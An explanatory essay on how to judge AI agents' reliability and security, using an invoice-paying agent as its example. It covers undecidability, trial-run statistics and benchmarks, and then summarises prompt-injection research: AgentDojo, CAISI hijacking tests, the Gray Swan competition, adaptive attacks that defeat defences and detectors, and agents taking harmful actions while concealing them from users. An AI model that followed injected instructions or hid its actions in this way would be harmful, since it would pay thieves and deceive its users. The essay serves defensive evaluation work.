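| What the checker gives up | How it could work | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Never rejecting a safe agent | Pass only agents that it can prove safe | Some good agents never get approval |
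| Never passing an unsafe agent | Simulate each agent for 1,000 steps and reject it only if it breaks the rule | An agent that misbehaves at step 1,001 passes |
| Always giving an answer | Simulate each agent until it breaks the rule | A safe agent can keep the checker running forever |

A checker that may run forever is not much use for approving agents, and Pérez-Acle's result means that no better search method would eventually approve every safe one. Some tools, such as ACaM, return "unknown" in difficult cases. The company must still decide whether to connect those agents, and so whether to risk approving an unsafe agent or rejecting a safe one.

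For payments, it is usually better to reject some safe agents than to admit unsafe ones. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier already works this way. It admits only extension programs that it can prove safe, so developers have to rewrite harmless programs that it rejects.

How many safe agents a check rejects depends on how crude it is. Pérez-Acle tried approving small finite machines only if the forbidden action appeared nowhere in them. This check never approved an unsafe machine, but it approved only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A similar check on the invoice agent would ban any action that could send money to a thief. That would rule out the payment tool as it stands, so the agent could not do its job.

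### Impossible in general, or impossible in practice?

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, is impossible in principle. They assume that it could run any program, would take the state of the world as its input, and could take at least one harmful action. They acknowledge that engineers verify restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also holds that powerful AI is uncontainable, but points out that their proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

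Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. He accepts that an algorithm can check one fixed, finite system at one moment, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. But no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification, so he concludes that an AI cannot be both fully general and certifiably safe as it changes. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, similarly argues that no procedure can reliably certify that a system has general intelligence.

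The point about modification matters for present agents too, since some of them revise their own memory and instructions. But the theorem concerns predicting the effect of every possible change in advance. The owner of an invoice agent has a much easier problem, because they can forbid changes to its instructions or check each new version before using it.

Turing showed that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. This is known as the halting problem. A checker can still tell for some programs, such as one that adds two numbers and stops. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) takes the halting problem to show that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them", which is false as a general claim.

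Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that developers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems. They also want every system to be guaranteed to stop. A language model computes each token in a fixed number of operations, but an agent that runs the model in a loop might never stop. A limit on the number of steps guarantees that the loop will end.

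Software engineers have worked with undecidability for decades in much this way. The Java virtual machine checks some properties of a program before running it and others while it runs. The Ethereum blockchain limits the computation in each transaction, so none can run forever. McCann likewise accepts that nobody can decide in advance what an arbitrary agent program will do, and proposes checking each action the program requests, which is a finite piece of data.

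Even Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people use their phones every day without proof that an app will not set off a nuclear war. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence without proof. They may be right, because a system that can write programs to defeat its checkers is much more like the adversary in the proofs. The reply from Melo and colleagues seems much stronger for an invoice agent with four tools.

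### Size and open inputs

A tester is likely to run out of time long before undecidability becomes relevant. Melo and colleagues note that if a system's input has a fixed length of L bits, a checker can settle any question about its output by trying all 2ᴸ inputs. A 1,000-character email at eight bits per character has 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible emails, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, though nearly all of them would be gibberish. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ steps as a rough limit for a practical check. The invoice agent's problem is therefore decidable in theory, but trying every input would take far too long, even for a single short email read by a model with no randomness.

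Large language models are also too big to check by analysing the model itself instead of trying inputs. Melo and colleagues mention a method that divides a neural network's possible inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly, so that a checker can examine each region instead of each input. This can help with small networks, but a large language model has billions of parameters and far too many regions to examine.

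Checking every email would also require a way to tell whether each payment was right, and the email may not contain enough information to decide. Suppose the paper supplier moves to a new bank and sends notice that its account now ends in 8872. A thief in control of the supplier's mailbox could send the same message about his own account. The agent would receive the same text in both cases, so an analyst who knew exactly how it would respond still could not say whether the payment was correct. The company can avoid this problem by allowing payments only to accounts already in the ledger. That rule is easy to check, but it also blocks payments to a supplier's genuine new account until a clerk has confirmed the change.

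Without such a rule, the answer to the yes-or-no question is probably already known. The invoice agent's payment tool accepts any account number, and its model gives almost any string of digits at least a tiny probability, so the agent could in principle pay a thief. The company needs to know how likely this is with the mail it receives, and none of these theorems addresses that.

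## How much do successful trial runs prove?

The company can estimate how often its agent pays the wrong account by running it on test invoices with a simulated bank. Suppose for now that nobody is trying to trick the agent and that the test invoices resemble the real ones. The agent handles each invoice in a separate run, and the company expects 10,000 runs a day. Its testers do 300 runs, and every payment goes to the right account.

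### What 300 clean runs rule out

Let p be the probability that a run fails, here by sending money to the wrong account. If the runs are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more or less likely, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can then work out which failure rate would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

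p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So after n clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. The approximation is good when n is more than about 30.

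| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would mean at 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 1 every ten days |

The true failure rate could be far below the limit, but 300 runs are too few to establish that. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs would pass a 300-run test about 74% of the time, and once deployed it would make around ten wrong payments a day.

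If the testers see one failure in 300 runs, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact limit for any number of failures. *READY or Not* (2026) uses it on 375 held-back cases to decide whether agents qualify for deployment. The team first used other cases to set the score above which an agent could act without human review, and did not adjust it afterwards. Even success in all 375 cases would have established only that the success rate was at least about 99.2%.

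Testers also need to decide the number of runs beforehand. Suppose they stop at the first failure, edit the prompt and start again, until some version completes 300 runs without a failure. If none of the edits helps and the failure rate stays at 1%, each version still has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. After 20 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is about 63%. A final test on fresh invoices, with the number of runs fixed in advance, avoids this problem.

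### When 300 runs are worth fewer

The testers might use 30 invoices and run each one ten times. If the agent always handled a given invoice the same way, the repeats would add nothing, and the limit would be about 10% instead of 1%. Agents do vary between repeats, so the evidence is usually worth something in between. A common approximation is that n runs, with m on each invoice, are worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

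independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same invoice. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the limit is about 5.5%. New invoices are therefore better than repeats for estimating the overall failure rate.

Runs on different invoices can share a cause of failure too. If the hosted ledger returns wrong account numbers for an hour, every payment in that hour may go to the wrong account. Testers who did all 300 runs in one afternoon, while the ledger was working correctly, would have learned very little about the risk of such failures.

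Test cases must also be statistically representative of real use, because a program's reliability can differ greatly from one user to another, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Testers can easily choose an unrepresentative sample. If they take invoices from an archive of paid ones, for example, they leave out every invoice that a clerk queried or rejected, and these are probably the hardest. The mix of invoices may also change after the test.

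A person or program also has to recognise the failures. If a grader catches only a share d of them, the limit becomes 3/(d × n). In Huyut's simulated bank, for example, a grader who believed the agents' false denials would catch at most 74% of violations, so the limit after 300 apparently clean runs would be at least 1.35%.

Published benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) have grading problems. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys, which mostly made good agents look worse. GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, could make agents look better than they were, because they could sometimes find the answers in a file or on a website that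 hosted the whole test. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues closed these loopholes for the final version of their study.

Finally, a failure rate counts every failure equally. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Suppose an agent does 10,000 runs a day and 1% of them leave an invoice unpaid. If each costs £5 of a clerk's time, the total is £500 a day. If one run in 100,000 also sends £500,000 to a stranger, those payments cost an average of £50,000 a day, yet a test of 300 runs has only a 0.3% chance of including one. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

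### Ten tools and twenty steps

Testers cannot avoid relying on a sample by trying every possible sequence of tool calls. An agent with ten tools can choose any of them at each step, so twenty calls have 10²⁰ possible sequences. At a billion runs a second, trying each sequence once would take more than 3,000 years. The invoice agent has only four tools, but twenty calls still have about a trillion possible sequences. These counts exclude differences in the values passed to the tools, and an eight-digit account number alone gives every payment call 100 million variants.

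This rules out exhaustive testing but does not affect the 3/n limit. An opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. Similarly, most of the 10²⁰ orders are nonsense that a model would hardly ever produce, and a random sample of runs will mostly contain the common ones.

Testers learn little from a sample about any trajectory it misses. If the bank's connection never dropped halfway through a payment during the test, 300 clean runs are no evidence about whether the agent would pay twice if that happened. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule of three to put an upper limit on how often an agent will meet something new. If the last 150 conversations contained no new kind of decision, with 95% confidence fewer than 2% of future conversations will contain one. The count has to start again whenever the mix of tasks changes. For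 the invoice agent, 2% would still be up to 200 runs a day in untested situations. The result also depends on how the developers group situations, because if every differently worded email counted as new, the agent would meet something new on every run.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmarks often report pass@k, the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task. This makes sense for writing code that a tester can check, since the developer can throw away the failed attempts. It makes much less sense for payments. *τ-bench* introduced a stricter measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If an agent has probability p of succeeding at a task, then

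pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

Benchmarks average these figures over their tasks, and the average depends on how the failures are spread. Take two agents that each handle 80% of attempts correctly over 100 invoices:

| Agent | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails on the same 20 invoices | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance on every invoice | over 99.9% | 17% |

The company would much rather have the agent that always fails on the same 20 invoices. Once the testers know what kind of invoice it fails on, they can send those invoices to a clerk. The other agent might fail on any invoice, and its success on one in a trial is weak evidence that it will succeed on the same invoice again.

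Real agents tend to fall between these two. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that in 2024 GPT-4o succeeded at 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but that its pass^8 was only 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have completed some tasks quite reliably and others rarely. GPT-4o is long out of date, but the same calculation applies to any model.

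Testers usually estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs by calculating the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. This estimate is very noisy when there are few runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. Its estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains no failure. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, its true pass^8, the chance of eight successes in a row, is about 17%.

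At the company's scale, k is much larger than eight. If the agent fails once in 100,000 runs, it has about a 90% chance of getting through a day of 10,000 runs without a wrong payment, but only about a 5% chance of getting through a month.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistent agents are. The team says in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026) that the original study covered 14 models, over 500 benchmark runs and twelve metrics. The study's final version covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

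The team used the 26 airline tasks and 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. Agents attempted each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the data format and made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were. It did not test attacks on the agents. The metrics measure consistency, robustness to these disturbances, whether an agent can predict its own failures, and safety, meaning how often and how badly it breaks the rules.

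To measure outcome consistency, the team calculates the share of successful attempts at each task, p̂, and averages (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score about 0.87 if one of the five attempts had a different outcome on a fifth of its tasks and all five agreed on the rest. The preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to any task without unanimous results, so its scores were too low.

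An agent can be consistent without being accurate, because one that fails every time is also consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeded only 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80 for consistency, while the most accurate succeeded 80% of the time and scored 0.85. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways. Agents generally chose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order.

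Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did much worse on reworded requests. In the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The best recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones.

The study's main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA, but no more reliable. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores may understate what current agents can do. The team tried only one harness per benchmark and used an older language model, GPT-4o, to judge violations. The study is also too small to confirm very high reliability. If an agent had succeeded in all five attempts at all 26 airline tasks, the study could only have shown that its failure rate was below about 2.3%, even assuming all 130 runs were independent.

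Accuracy might eventually become so high that consistency hardly matters. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the threshold for high-stakes autonomous work at between 99.9% and 99.999% in *New Paper*, their article about the study. They doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach it, because they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before. They acknowledge that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. A buyer would still need evidence that an agent had reached the threshold, and showing 99.999% reliability by trial runs alone takes 300,000 runs without a failure.

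### The lesson from aircraft software

Aircraft engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

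Fixing bugs during testing does not solve the problem. Other researchers had recorded how the failure rates of six programs changed as bugs were removed. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, extended those trends and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing first finds the bugs that cause frequent failures, so each further improvement takes longer. A repair may also introduce a new bug, and the only way to be confident that it has not is to run the program for a long time again.

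Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how far a clean record should reassure somebody who starts with no information about the failure rate. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. If we count runs instead of hours, the invoice agent, after 300 clean runs, has an even chance of another 300 and about a 3% chance of a full day without a wrong payment.

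This is too pessimistic for someone who already has good reasons to trust the agent, but those reasons need evidence too. Suppose a supplier has built nine agents that all proved reliable, and the tenth is much like them. If we again start from no information, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a run of n successes, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives the tenth agent a 10 in 11 chance of being reliable. That is encouraging, but far too low for a flight computer. An assessor who tests a system for only a thousand hours can conclude that it will probably run for a million only if they essentially believed that before testing.

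Their argument is now widely accepted. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

But an invoice agent does not need to be as reliable as a flight computer. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a system that receives inputs slowly and that testers can run quickly. If a run takes a minute, 300,000 runs take about 208 days on one machine or two days on a hundred. At ten pence each, they would cost £30,000, which a company making 10,000 payments a day might well accept. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take three billion clean runs, or 57 years on the same hundred machines.

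Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They say the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the claim and how much testing somebody will pay for, and deny having set a fixed number. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible by then, but they warn that with such tests, the remaining doubt is about the simulation and the program that judges the results.

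### Getting more from each run

Simulation helps in testing the invoice agent because testers who create an invoice know which account is right. However, the invoices must vary enough. If a generator produces 300,000 invoices from 50 templates, the results may provide little more evidence than 50 independent runs. The program that judges the results must also be extremely accurate. If it raises a false alarm once in 1,000 runs, somebody must investigate about 300 alarms to find out whether the agent failed in any run.

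Testers can also concentrate on the cases that worry them, which is called stratified sampling. Suppose 1% of invoices give a new bank account. A random sample of 300 would contain only about three, so the testers collect and test 300 of these invoices instead. If all go well, the limit on the failure rate for this group is 1%. Since the group makes up 1% of all invoices, it accounts for at most one failure in 10,000 runs overall, or about one a day. A random sample would need about 30,000 clean runs to support a limit that low.

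The company can use fewer runs only if it knows how common these invoices are, and the result covers only failures on them. The agent could still fail on the other 99% of invoices at a rate that 300 runs would miss. To claim a failure rate of one in 10,000 for the whole agent, the company needs many more runs on ordinary invoices or some other reason to trust the agent with them.

Methods for estimating rare events reduce the number of runs needed by breaking a failure into stages. Suppose the agent skips the ledger lookup in one run in 100, and one in 1,000 of those runs ends in a wrong payment. The overall failure rate is then one in 100,000, so testers would need about a million ordinary runs to see ten failures. Instead, they could do 10,000 ordinary runs, save the 100 or so in which the agent skipped the lookup, and continue each one 100 times from that point. This would also produce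 about ten failures, but from roughly 20,000 full or partial runs. *AgentWorld* similarly restarts a finished simulation from several checkpoints to estimate how well the agent will do from each.

To do this, testers must be able to save and restore the entire simulated world, including the mailbox and the bank. The ten failures may come from only a few starting points, which would make the estimate less certain than if they had arisen separately. The method also misses any failure that skips the chosen stage, such as a wrong payment made after the agent checked the ledger but misread it.

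A company can also search for failures by altering invoices and keeping the alterations that bring the agent closer to a mistake. This can find a fault in hours that random testing might not find in months. But if the search finds nothing, the testers cannot estimate a failure rate from that, because they do not know how likely the search was to find an existing fault. Even a well-measured failure rate applies only to invoices that arrive by chance, and a thief who discovers the one in 100,000 that fools the agent can send it on purpose.

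## What do attack tests on agents show?

To find out whether someone could fool the invoice agent on purpose, the company's testers have to play the thief.

### Building an attack test

The testers need a legitimate task for the agent, a goal for the attacker, a place where hostile text can enter, and a way to check what happened. For the invoice agent, the task is the clerk's usual instruction to pay whatever is due. The attacker wants a payment to the account ending in 8872, and the hostile text goes in an attachment. After the run, a program searches the pretend bank's records for that payment, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's closing message. The testers should also count how many genuine invoices the agent paid, because an agent that refused every invoice would resist the attack but fail at its task.

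The best-known test with this design is AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack messaging account and a bank, and gives the agent tools for each. In every scenario, a user requests an ordinary task, and the data the agent reads while doing it contains an attack. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

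AgentDojo comes with ready-made attacks, and scores against these are now mainly of historical interest. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) say in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, that by mid-2025 such fixed attacks no longer worked on the leading models.

### New attacks on the same model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had already found a problem with such scores in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model that was then among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest ready-made attack hijacked these agents 11% of the time.

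CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and measured them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, although nobody had designed them for those settings. The model was the same throughout, so the earlier 11% success rate reflected the age of AgentDojo's attacks as much as it reflected the model.

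In a separate experiment, CAISI tested attacks aimed at five different goals. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and email a ransom demand. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt each. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, nearly all of them would succeed at least once in 25 attempts. The average was only 80%, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time. CAISI also found that success rates differed widely between attack goals, and warns that a low rate for stealing files could still matter more than a high one for sending a harmless email.

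### A competition against 13 models

A few testers working for a few days can miss many weaknesses, so Gray Swan, a company that sells attack testing, invited the public to attack agents for prizes totalling $40,000. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse the results with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

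The agents used office and shopping tools, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen. Participants could see the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to make it take. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply.

Attack attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% against Kimi K2, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. The GPT-5 models also resisted attacks well. More capable models were reliably safer only within some developers' ranges. All these models are now at least a generation old.

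The rate per attempt makes the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, look safer than it was. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it, and about 60 (0.5%) succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results (35%). Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37.

The requirement to hide the action also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, and only about half of those met the rules on its reply. The requirement makes sense for studying attacks that users would not notice, but it excludes attacks that do harm the agent then discloses, such as when an invoice agent pays a thief and tells the user.

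Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is to a single attack, because real attackers would usually know less about the agent. The rates seem too low for an upper limit, because they include clumsy first attempts in the average, and a skilled attacker would do better. On the other hand, most models ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the organisers asked for outside filters to be disabled. The rates are better for comparing models than for predicting how often real attacks would succeed, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against using them to measure security in deployment.

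Successful attacks also kept coming at a fairly steady rate until the end. Gray Swan's summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), reports no sign of a plateau. If the participants had been close to finding all the attacks that worked, new successes should have become rarer.

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model to see which ones transferred. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, an open model, and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. Those that had originally worked on Opus transferred best, with success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. None of those that had originally worked on Qwen worked on Opus. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

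An attacker doesn't necessarily need access to a company's agent to prepare an attack on it, because an attack developed on a stronger model has a good chance of working on a weaker one.

### Why a 1% success rate is high

Suppose an attack on the invoice agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for pass@k. If p is 1%, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

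| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The same formula applies to accidents. If the agent mishandled 1% of ordinary invoices, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 invoices would also be 63%. But about 99 of every 100 would go through correctly, and the company could estimate the yearly cost of the mistakes and decide whether to accept it.

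A thief chooses the amount and the account, and can wait until the agent has passed its tests. Failed attempts may cost almost nothing, and the thief can reuse one that succeeds. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, a thief would need about 200 on average to find an attack that works, and that attack might then work about half the time.

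Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same attachment 100 times may achieve little if the agent always recognises the attack, which is presumably why CAISI's average rose no higher than 80%. An attacker who changes the attachment after each failure may do better than the formula suggests.

To do that, the attacker needs to know what happened. A thief can see whether the money has arrived, but every failed invoice gives the company a chance to notice him. He can reduce this risk by practising on his own agent, built with the same model, and sending the company only the finished attack. A limit on suspicious invoices from one sender would therefore help against a thief who experiments on the live agent, but much less against one who has already practised.

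### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test defences against prompt injection on fixed lists of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt to each defence. Some of the 12 are meant to protect agents from injected instructions, and others are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a chatbot.

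The automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes some attacks, runs them against the defended model, scores the results, and uses the scores to propose better attacks. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising attacks. In another, reinforcement learning trains the attacking model by rewarding it for successful attacks.

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded only 1% or 2% of the time against three of the defences, Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MetaSecAlign, but the adaptive attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time against all three. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and MetaSecAlign trains the model to resist injected instructions.

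Nasr and colleagues also tested four detectors that screen text for attacks. Adaptive attacks got past three of them over 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many of these attacks presented the attacker's goal as a routine step the agent had to complete before finishing the user's task, and contained nothing obviously hostile. A detector strict enough to block such text would also block many genuine messages.

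Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew how it worked succeeded 95%. It's therefore risky for a company to rely on attackers not knowing which defence it uses.

People were still better attackers than the programs at that time. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while human participants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

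The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests had a lot of computing power and, when attacking detectors, could see how suspicious the detector rated each attempt. A real attacker might have neither advantage. The tests were meant to find out whether the defences could be broken at all, so the figures don't show what resources an attacker would need to break them.

Later studies found the same gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that stopped most attacks in fixed tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks on a small open model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defended set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that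 held was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it, which let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

An adaptive attack can also fail because the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training models to resist injection, tried a published attack program on its models. In most set-ups, the program never achieved even a partial success, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper claims only that its method resists fixed attacks, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

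*AutoDojo* (2026), an adaptive version of this kind of benchmark, sometimes had a lower attack success rate than the old fixed attacks. Its rules required the program to write a new attack even when an old one already worked. Real attackers can reuse old attacks, so testers should count a scenario as broken if either kind succeeds.

### The newest models

The leading models have become much harder to attack. Kurakin and colleagues at DeepMind report that attacks reused from Gray Swan's competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They built a stronger attacker to test whether this meant the problem was solved.

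They wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants the agent to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record blood-pressure readings. This tests whether the model can tell its user's instructions from a stranger's. A model might refuse an openly criminal goal only because it recognises a crime. The harmless version is arguably the better test for the invoice agent, because paying a supplier's new account looks like ordinary work.

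The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents working in pairs. The group shared notes and a ranking of its best attempts, and had 320 attempts in total at each scenario.

| Model under attack | Scenarios broken by Gemini 3.8 Flash in 150 attempts (of 100) | Scenarios broken by Gemini 4 Argon in 150 attempts | Scenarios broken by Gemini 4 Argon in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
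| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 93 | 99 | 99 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash broke none of the scenarios when it attacked Gemini 4 Argon, so a tester who had only that attacker would have recorded a perfect result. Two weaker attackers also broke none. But when Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it broke 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and another 21 with the rest of its budget. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could read the defending model's reasoning, it broke eight scenarios instead of none.

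These results probably overstate the danger to a complete product. The team turned off the defences that Google runs outside the model, and some models that recorded a stranger's blood pressure might have refused an instruction to steal. In a smaller experiment with those defences on, an attacker using GLM-5.3 hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. A publicly available attack program succeeded in two of the scenarios.

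Developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the same card gives an adaptive attack success rate of 0.41% for coding, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September card, reports a further improvement. By November, Anthropic had a newer model, whose card is reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

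An improvement from 2.09% to 0.41% is substantial, but a buyer needs to know what the percentages measure. If they are the share of scenarios that an attacker can break in 200 attempts, 0.41% is very low. If they are the success rate of each attempt, and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts at the 0.41% rate has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What a company can conclude

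A successful attack is strong evidence because it shows the agent can fail in this way. Testers still need to confirm that the attack worked, since automated graders make mistakes. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. Testers should also ask whether a real attacker could have known and done as much as they did. If so, the company has a real weakness to deal with, even if the attack worked only once.

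Attack tests can also show whether a new version is better than the old one, if the attacker, the number of attempts and the harness stay the same. Rankings seem more stable than the rates. Gemini 4 Argon came first against every attacker Kurakin and colleagues tried, even though the rates changed a great deal. But rankings can change too. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the weakest model in Gray Swan's competition, yet Qwen3 VL did worse when Dziemian and colleagues reran the selected attacks. A new version may also do better on a fixed list of attacks only because its developer trained it on them.

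If every attack in a test fails, another attack could still work. The rule of three doesn't apply to 300 failed attacks, because a real attacker doesn't choose attacks at random from the testers' list. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The strength of this evidence depends on the testers' effort and skill.

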